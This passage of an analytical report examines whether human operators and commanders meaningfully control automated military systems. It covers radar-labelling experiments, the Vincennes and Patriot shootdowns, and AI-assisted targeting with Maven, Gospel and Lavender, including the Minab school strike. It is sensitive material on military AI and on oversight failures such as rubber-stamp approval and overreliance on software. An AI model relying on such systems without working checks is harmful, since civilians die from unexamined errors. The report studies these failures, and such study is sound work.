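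The third remedy is to have the operator decide before seeing the program's label. The operator then has to look at the aircraft's data instead of copying the label. The operator's first answers also give the designer a record of how the operator's errors differ from the program's. But this takes time, and at 12 seconds per aircraft, as in Kaza and colleagues' model of their volunteers, thirty aircraft would take six minutes.

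The participants from West Point and the public all decided before seeing the advice, yet they still followed some wrong advice. Because no group saw the advice first, the experiment cannot show whether deciding first helped. Deciding first could also make people defend their first answer and reject good advice.

Combining the machine's opinion with one's own is a separate skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a radiology study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own, even though agreement means less when both opinions come from the same evidence. Having the radar operator decide before seeing the machine's opinion would not prevent the second mistake, because both opinions would still rest on the same track.

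### The experiment that is missing

No experiment described here varies these remedies on trained operators while also testing both kinds of machine error. One that did would need a few features:

- **Participants:** air-defence operators, each assigned to a group at random.
- **Remedies:** half of the operators decide before they see the program's label. Half train on the program's past mistakes, with the answers revealed. Half see the data behind each label. Crossing these gives eight groups, and a ninth works without the program.
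- **Program errors:** the program misses some hostile aircraft, flags some harmless ones, and is confidently wrong about a known share of both.
- **Measurements:** the researchers count how many wrong labels the operators correct and how many right labels they spoil, with misses and false alarms kept apart.

The experiment is large but feasible. If operators normally correct 50% of the program's misses and a remedy raises this to 60%, the researchers need about 385 misses with the remedy and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The crossed design lets them use the same 770 misses to test all three remedies. The cruder radar program misses about four hostile aircraft in every 100, so the operators would have to label some 20,000 aircraft. At 12 seconds each, that would take about 68 hours, or two hours for each of 34 operators. The experiment would need somewhat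 more time than this, because one operator's mistakes tend to resemble each other and deciding first takes longer.

These numbers are based on the assumption that one aircraft in five is hostile, far more than operators normally meet. The researchers would therefore also need to run some longer sessions with fewer hostile aircraft to see how far the correction rate falls.

If showing the data or training with feedback let operators correct many more wrong labels without spoiling right ones, the result would strongly support the central claim of coactive design, that designers can build a relationship in which people catch a machine's mistakes. If having operators decide first worked better than either, designers should keep the operator's judgement separate from the program's, even though this takes longer. If operators in every group approved most of the program's mistakes, an air force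 could not count a veto as a safeguard. It would do better to give operators their own aircraft to label, or a source of information that the program does not use.

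## Do handoffs give people enough time and information? Evidence from air defence

An operator can correct a wrong label only if the case arrives with enough information and enough time to use it. Most experiments in the last section gave each participant one complete case at a time. In air defence, a case often passes through several machines and people before anyone decides, and it can lose information at each step.

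### What has to pass

Four kinds of handoff could happen at the radar screen. The program may refer an aircraft to the operator, or give up control altogether because a data feed has failed. The operator may take control after noticing that the program is going wrong. At the end of a shift, a new crew relieves the old one. The receiver always needs the same four kinds of information, but their content differs:

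| Handoff | Current state | Confidence | What has been tried | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program refers a case | The aircraft's track and data | The estimate of *p* and the reading that made the case doubtful | Checks already run, such as the flight schedule | Seconds until someone needs a label |
| Program gives up control | Which jobs it has stopped doing | Which of its sensors and recent labels are suspect | Attempts to recover | How long the work can go unattended |
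| Operator takes control | What the program was about to do | Why the operator distrusts it | Labels it has already sent to other crews | When its pending actions take effect |
| New crew relieves old | Every open case and every changed setting | Which reports the old crew doubted | Calls made and answers still awaited | The deadline for each case |

An operator's needs when taking control from the program are easy to overlook because the operator starts that handoff. The program also has to register that it is no longer in charge, or both may act on the same aircraft. A relief crew can come in early, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, but the other handoffs may leave only seconds to prepare.

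### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. The main record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. Two more senior officers, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments and disagreed on an important point.

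The ship was fighting small Iranian boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian military also used. Aegis detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent much of that time dealing with the boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other had thrown books and equipment around the control room.

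Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported and remembered:

| | On the Aegis tapes | Reported or believed by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,400 feet when the captain fired | A descent during the last half-minute |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification code | One code, in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a military code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
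| Route | Inside a civilian airway 20 miles wide, three to four miles from its centre line | Off the line that airliners normally followed |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on a device that reads identification signals, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept reading signals from an area near the airport instead of following the airliner. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. The operator announced a possible F-14. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the crew continued to treat the airliner as a fighter.

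The crew looked for the flight in the timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office. They also took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. Yet the Navy's own briefing had told ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency, so the crew could not use silence there to tell a fighter from an airliner. Warnings on the civilian distress frequency did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic controllers to monitor that frequency.

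The crew had some reason to expect a military aircraft. US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

### Distrust or a poor display?

Kahn and colleagues, in their paper on West Point cadets, use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. But Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this still required human judgement. If Crowe was right, the crew could not have rejected a correct identification from Aegis, because it had not made one.

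The crew overlooked the correct altitude in Aegis, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But the crew also trusted a machine's misleading reading when they accepted the military code, so neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias describes the whole case.

When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors had misread their radar data. Good evidence supports this. Crist pointed out that the captain's main adviser on air threats could have glanced at the console in front of him and seen the altitude rising. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting a descent.

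There is also good evidence that the display was poor. The four large screens in front of the captain and his advisers could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a smaller readout at each console, among about ten other items. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the altitude, wait, and read it again.

They had time to compare two altitude readings. The airliner was climbing at roughly 30 feet per second, so readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. But the people who needed the answer were also managing a gun battle, and an upward arrow on the large screen would have saved them the comparison. Crowe recommended looking into such a display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Defense Secretary expected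 both changes to the displays and psychological testing of operators, so the Pentagon evidently thought the displays and the operators were both at fault.

Cox gives another explanation for the reported descent. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was using for it. 4474 was reassigned to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

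Fogarty's report rules out a "track crossover" because no other aircraft shared the airliner's track number during the period. But someone could still have used the airliner's old number, 4474. According to the tapes, a British warship had reported a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474, and someone on the *Vincennes* called up that track for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the crew's wrong figure for the airliner. That may be a coincidence, and investigators could not recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had selected on their consoles. If Cox is right, the crew read the display correctly but for the wrong aircraft. Showing altitude in larger figures might not have helped them, but a warning that 4474 now referred to a different aircraft would have.

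Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. Standing instructions classed every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and Crowe believed the captain would have had to treat such an aircraft much like an F-14. If Crowe was right, a better display would have made little difference unless the Navy also changed the default label. Crist said he would have the instruction corrected.

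### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system provided a clearer case of people accepting a machine's mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The software had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

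*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) links the shootdowns to how the Army ran Patriot. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, in which Patriot fires at a threat unless someone stops it. Critics said training relied on rote drills instead of teaching crews to use judgement. Patriot had also gained a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at a track that the software had misidentified.

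*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes these shootdowns as among the most tragic consequences of automation bias. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. It criticized Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The term "automation bias" can make it sound as though the operators' thinking was the whole problem.

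The default had a sensible purpose, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. But the software's label also determined how much time the crew thought they had. Once the software had labelled an aircraft a missile, waiting to check would have seemed dangerous. A referral that includes the time left should therefore also include how much time there would be if the label were wrong.

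### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Patriot and Aegis offer much the same choices about what to automate. Either can leave identification to people, identify tracks itself, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used these choices very differently, with the Army favouring the machine's decisions and the Navy its sailors'. Several sailors could work on identifying a track by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode.

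Both services had a disaster, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. This is clear, but the comparison cannot show which approach is safer because it covers only a few accidents, in different wars and involving different threats, and does not count the aircraft that either system correctly left alone.

The Navy's scepticism did not necessarily make its crews slower to fire. A 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote as evidence of this scepticism, warns that the identification equipment may not be working and tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and cannot get the right reply. Distrusting a machine can therefore be as dangerous as trusting it if the fallback is to treat an aircraft as hostile.

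### The three properties, with hindsight

Interdependence analysis would sort these problems by observability, predictability and directability:

| | *Vincennes* | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| **Observability** | The large screens had no altitude | The displays did not suit the mission |
| **Predictability** | The identification reader did not follow the selected aircraft, and a track number changed | Rote drills gave crews little practice in anticipating wrong classifications |
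| **Directability** | The captain could hold fire, and did so at 20 miles | Crews could refuse or stop an engagement, but had little time |

Most of this only restates the inquiries' findings in new terms. Fogarty had already recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification reader follow the selected aircraft.

The analysis draws attention to a detail in Fogarty's timeline that his recommendations do not address. The operator preparing the missiles pressed one button more than 20 times without effect, because the ship's air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorization. The coordinator, meanwhile, repeatedly pressed "engage" when the console required a choice of weapon. The delay did no harm because the launch should not have happened, but similar difficulties may make it just as hard for a crew to cancel an order.

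The crew had tagged the airliner as an F-14 on the large screen, although the system's own record of that track contained no military code. Software could have compared the two and flagged the conflict. Asking what the machine needs from people suggests this further remedy, but Fogarty's published recommendations include nothing like it.

An interdependence analysis table would also have a column for the *Sides*. Two of its sailors thought the aircraft was a regular airliner, and its captain judged that it did not threaten his ship. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. A designer who listed the *Sides* as a supporter would at least have had to ask how its crew could voice disagreement.

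All of this is much easier to see in hindsight, because anyone who knows that the aircraft was an airliner also knows which conflict the software should have flagged. On an ordinary day the software might flag dozens of harmless conflicts, and a crew in a gun battle would probably ignore them. A fairer test would be to give analysts the designs of several air-defence systems, without saying which had led to accidents, and ask them to predict the failures.

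### Two loops at different speeds

A table of capacities doesn't show how long anything takes. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) use a model from a 2022 paper by LaMonica and colleagues, in which the person and the machine each run a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds, and they meet only where one party observes the other's action.

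The analyst draws both loops, marks each point where they meet, and asks what could go wrong there. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In an invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. Its recommendation may change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. After a few such failures, the controller may start to ignore the system, or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

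Suppose the program at the radar screen updates its labels every four seconds and the operator needs 12 seconds to judge an aircraft. The program will update each label three times during that judgement. If its estimate of *p* fluctuates around the threshold of 0.4, the label may keep changing. A designer could make the label steadier by having it change to "hostile" only when the estimate rises above 0.45 and back only when it falls below 0.35, but the label would then sometimes respond late to a real change.

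The same model gives a different view of the *Vincennes*. Aegis detected the airliner almost at once, so a faster radar would have saved very little time. But nearly half of the seven minutes had passed before Rogers learned of a possible threat. Fogarty wrote that naval weapons often react faster than sensors can evaluate a target.

Larwood and colleagues offer a way to find such problems early in a project. They do not measure how long people take at each step, so a designer would have to add timings from trials with real crews. Their example also does not test whether analysts who use the method find more problems than those who don't.

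### What would show that a handoff works

The U.S. Department of Defense's inquiry suggested having some of the drones in missile exercises fly like airliners. Researchers could build on this to test a handoff by randomly assigning crews to the old or new design and keeping them busy with a second task. For some aircraft, crews would receive a misleading identification code, an outdated track number or a colleague's mistaken report.

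The researchers would vary the time left, perhaps from 30 seconds to three minutes, to find the point at which decisions get worse. They would also pause some runs just after a handoff and ask the receiver about the aircraft's state, the sender's confidence, what the sender had tried and the time left. Comparing the answers with the logs would show whether the receiver had taken in the information or it had only appeared on a screen. The score would have to count both airliners fired on and attackers let through, since a crew could avoid the first mistake by never firing.

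Such a trial could show that one design is better than another, but it is unlikely to show that either is safe enough. If crews fired on none of 300 simulated airliners, the true rate of firing on airliners could still be as high as 1%. An air-defence force would therefore also need records from ordinary operations, such as each time a crew changed an aircraft's identification and how many seconds the crew had left to decide. If that time shrank as traffic grew, the handoff would be getting worse even if nobody had fired on an airliner.

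## Does human approval amount to control in military targeting?

An air-defence crew has minutes to judge an aircraft on its screen. In a planned air campaign, most targets are buildings or other fixed sites, and many people work on each one before a commander approves the attack. By then, the most important judgement may be years old, such as an analyst's entry that a compound belongs to the enemy's navy.

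### What the approver inherits

Armed forces organize this work in different ways, but it usually includes six roles. The US military calls the whole sequence a "kill chain".

| Role | Question about a building | What the approver takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | What is there, and how recent is the evidence? | Someone would have noticed and reported a change |
| Nominating | Why would striking it help the operation? | The building is what the database calls it |
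| Validating | Is it a military site, and is it still one? | The validator looked beyond the nominator's sources |
| Legal review | Would an attack be lawful, given these facts? | The lawyer received true facts |
| Approving | Should the attack go ahead? | – |
| Assessing afterwards | What did the attack hit, and whom did it harm? | Lessons from earlier mistakes reached the people who keep the data |

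A lawyer or commander who receives a file on a naval headquarters will judge whether to attack a naval headquarters. If the building is now a school, their judgment may be well reasoned but useless. Five people can agree on a target because they all relied on the same database entry, just as the radar operator and the program could agree because they shared a bad track.

### What Maven does

Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for using AI in targeting, has two parts, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Computer vision software finds vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, brings many sources of data into one display. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los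 Angeles Times, the system combines more than 150 kinds of data and is now used between the first intelligence and the later reviews.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows that correctly detecting an object may not establish whether it is a threat. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The vehicle held three men who, by the survivor's account, were farm labourers driving home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but someone still had to judge whether it was a threat, and had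 very little time to do so.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, contains the most quoted figure about Maven. It reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had roughly matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to pursue or drop. If 20 people shared those equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

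The comparison covers speed and headcount, not how many decisions were right. Much of the time and labor saved was probably dull work. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. But some of the 2,000 staff may also have noticed when an entry looked wrong, and the staffing figure doesn't show whether anyone took over that checking.

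Accuracy figures for the detection software are scarce. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Those figures are too old to apply to the 2026 version of the software.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used two systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel suggests buildings, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that staff had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. At that rate, an army must either use far more reviewers or spend much less time reviewing each target.

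How much review took place is in dispute. Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender (2024), in *+972* magazine, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people at one stage, and that the army knew that roughly 10% of its marks were wrong.

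By those figures, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would have removed very few of them. A single officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The army gave *The Guardian* a different account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also describes Gospel's output as a recommendation that a researcher compares with their own identification.

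These accounts could be partly compatible if the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what happened under pressure. Statements from six anonymous officers cannot establish how long a typical review took, nor can an official description of what reviewers were supposed to do. The system's logs probably could, but the army has not published them.

### The war with Iran

The US military relied on Maven more heavily in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Bloomberg's sources said work on target lists, which once took hours, took several minutes.

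US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long a commander spent on each target, because several commanders can approve targets in parallel and staff had prepared many of them beforehand. In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, retired general Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command (Centcom), says his staff built the targeting system to handle over a thousand targets a day, with capacity for more.

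The role of language models is less clear. CNN's sources told Lyngaas that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The two reports may describe the same thing, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone nominates it. But if the software selects which hundred places an analyst looks at, it has already done much of the choosing. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that nobody outside the military knew exactly how the military was using Maven, and later reporting has revealed only some of the details.

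### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that 156 people died: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other counts differ somewhat.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.

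The newest official findings come from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. For its September 2026 report, which also covers other events in Iran, the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and evidence about the munitions. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes its finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The mission attributed the strike to the United States and, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports, found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

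The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, linked the explosion to a US attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May.

Most of the detail comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. They said one intelligence analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged comments about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By their account, someone fed that entry into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven returned the site as a recommended target for the first day.

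The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, but it could encourage the same overreliance if staff assume it catches everything.

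Some of the claims do not fit together well. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account rests on the building's old classification. Both could be true if the classification put the site on the target list and the report of a commander raised its priority. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images from 2018 show the pitch and the painted walls, so an image from 2019 should have shown them too. The images may have been older than reported, or the people who viewed them may not have recognized the school.

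Nobody has published whether an AI model classified the building, ranked it, or only displayed what the database held. It is also unknown how long the approving commander had to decide, what the file contained, and whether anyone looked at a recent image. NDTV's headline therefore goes further than the evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is more careful and notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

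The Pentagon's report might answer much of this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that the inquiry has been nearly complete for months, and ABC Color reported on 27 November that the inquiry's conclusions were still unpublished. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the bill may achieve little while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing.

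### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is one case, but Airwars has tried to look at many, using its records of alleged US strikes in Somalia. Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. According to Manson's book, Maven's computer vision reached a base in Somalia that month. The Intercept published the same analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) took the figures below from that analysis, except for the last row, which is derived from the others.

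| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths rose to 3.2 times their earlier level, but most of that increase reflects the number of strikes, which rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, which could easily be chance. A gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if the underlying rate had not changed.

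Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths per strike. The military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that firm conclusions about AI's role are nearly impossible to draw.

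The analysis is still useful against the claim, often made by supporters of military AI, that it makes targeting more precise and so protects civilians. Shabibi looked for a sign of this in Somalia and found none. The data cannot rule out that Maven helped but looser rules outweighed the benefit. Still, anyone who makes the claim ought to have better data, which only the Pentagon could supply.

### The case for a responsible commander

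The Pentagon says a person makes the decision and is responsible for it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

The case that human approval amounts to control is stronger than critics usually allow. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for taking feasible precautions, whatever technology they use, so it needs no special rule for Maven, and commanders cannot escape responsibility by blaming a program. Commanders have always relied on staff work that they could not redo themselves, and a general who reinterpreted every satellite image would probably do it worse than the analysts.

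Militaries have also bombed the wrong building without AI. In 1999 US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. By the US government's account, intelligence staff had misidentified the building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. That sounds much like what happened at Minab 27 years later, but Maven was not involved in Belgrade. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Courts and military lawyers know how to handle such questions.

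But responsibility determines whom to hold to account after a strike. It may make commanders more careful beforehand, though that depends on someone holding them to account, which has not publicly happened over Minab. Even a careful commander may not know about a note in a system that nobody connected to the database, and being responsible for the strike does not change that.

### Approval without time, information or power

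Critics answer that a signature is weak evidence of control. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval may not be enough.

An approver can be said to control a type of mistake if they would probably respond differently to a nomination containing that mistake than to a correct one. This requires time to examine the case, information from outside the nomination, and the power to reject the nomination without proving it wrong. If any of these is missing, the approver will tend to approve good and bad targets alike. A *+972* source made this point when describing their role as little more than a stamp of approval.

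The experiments on reliance partly support the critics. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they could compare the advice with a picture in front of them, which an approver who sees only the file cannot do. Patriot crews had about a minute to exercise their authority to refuse.

Minab also shows why more time alone would not be enough. A commander who spent an hour on a file listing the site as a "Revolutionary Guard facility" might have become more confident in it. The hour would have helped only if someone had used it to obtain a current image or call an analyst who knew the site. That hour was probably available. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing through planned targets differs from responding to an attack, particularly when a country chooses when to begin.

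By the critics' standard, much of ordinary warfare also lacks human control, as Merel Ekelhof pointed out in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Pilots have long released weapons on coordinates that others chose, at targets they could barely see and knew little about. If control requires the last person in the sequence to understand the target, those pilots lacked it too, and AI has little to do with the problem.

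### Control through the chain of command

Ekelhof looks for control in the targeting process as a whole. Senior officers set the objectives and the rules of engagement. Other staff keep lists of protected sites, estimate civilian harm and choose weapons that limit it. The person who approves a strike works within these limits. A pilot who knows little about the target may be carrying out a decision over which the organization had plenty of control.

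Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, extends this idea as "meaningful human command". Devitt bases it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would set out in advance what an autonomous system may do, in which circumstances and within which limits, and would accept responsibility for it. This suits operations that run too fast for anyone to follow, because the commander does the careful thinking beforehand.

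For planned targets, this is the most accurate of the three accounts. According to Bloomberg, nearly everything that went wrong at Minab happened before the approval. Nobody transferred the analyst's remarks. Political leaders demanded an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalizing targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. These earlier choices had more effect than the final approval, so it makes sense to look for control in them as well as in the approval.

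Spreading control across an organization is risky, though, because everyone can assume that someone else has checked. Centcom staff expected Maven to catch old data, Palantir regarded the data as the government's job, and the approver presumably expected the staff to have dealt with it. Supporters of meaningful human command therefore have to accept the critics' test and apply it to each role. They should be able to name the person who would have caught an out-of-date entry and show that this person had the time, information and authority to do so. If there is no such person, the chain of command did not control that type of mistake, even if many people signed the file.

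### What the policies require

Official policies use similar phrases, and the differences between them have taken up years of negotiation.

| | Key phrase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What counts as appropriate |
| UK defence AI policy (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Whether this means live supervision or limits set in advance |
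| Draft text in the UN talks (2025) | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | What each context requires, and whether the text will bind anyone |

Of the three terms, "judgment" restricts the machine least, because a commander can exercise it once, when deciding to deploy a weapon, and never intervene again. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. "Involvement" is vague about the quality of the human's role, although British policy does rule out weapons that attack without human involvement. "Control" suggests that a person can still change the outcome, which helps to explain why campaigners want the word in a treaty and some governments do not.

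Lyngaas found that the US directive was still in force during the Iran war. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The negotiating group's mandate required it to report to that treaty's review conference in November 2026.

The British policy covers military AI in general, but all three phrases are mainly about weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Maven recommends targets for weapons that people launch. A missile fired at coordinates a commander approved can therefore satisfy every phrase in the table, even if software proposed the coordinates and the data were years out of date. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which is not binding, is more relevant because it also covers decision support. It calls for states to train the people who approve the use of military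 AI to guard against automation bias.

### What a role map would add

"A commander must approve every target" is one requirement. A designer who put the six roles into an interdependence analysis table and asked what each needs from the others would end up with several more, such as these:

| Role | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | A report that a site has changed reaches every system that lists the site |
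| Nominating | The file shows the date of the newest image and the last time a person confirmed what the site is used for |
| Validating | Staff have a written list of what the software checks and what it does not |
| Legal review | The lawyer can open the original evidence and send the file back |
| Approving | A target with an unfinished check waits, even if the deadline passes |
| Assessing afterwards | A confirmed mistake triggers a search for other targets with the same weakness |

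The third row, which concerns predictability, addresses the misunderstanding about Maven most directly and requires little more than a page of text and some training. The first row is harder to implement because someone has to pay for connecting old databases and someone else has to decide which analysts' remarks are worth acting on.

The requirement to delay a target until its checks are finished would affect tempo the most. Suppose a fresh look at a site takes 15 minutes, an invented but not excessive figure. Checking a thousand targets would then take 250 hours, or about three working days for ten people and 31 for one. With only one person, a commander would have to choose between delaying most of the targets and dropping the check. An approval rule alone does not make the commander face that choice openly, because one person can sign a thousand files quite quickly.

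Like the air-defence remedies, this list was made with hindsight, and staff would soon click through warnings about old images if most files contained them. The map also would not help if an organization did not want the checks. Civilian-harm reviews were routine by the time of the Iran war but never mandatory, and Centcom did not conduct one.

An interdependence analysis table can show who estimates civilian deaths and who sees the estimate, but it does not determine how many deaths a military advantage would justify, whether a government should have started the war, whether it is wrong to kill someone because a program gave them a high score, or who deserves blame. People could follow a well-designed process, with every role informed and every check complete, and still carry out an unlawful campaign very efficiently.

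### The records that would settle the factual dispute

Much of the argument over Gaza, Iran and Somalia is about facts that a targeting system could log automatically. The most useful records would be:

- for each target, whether AI took part and in which role, so that analysts could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules
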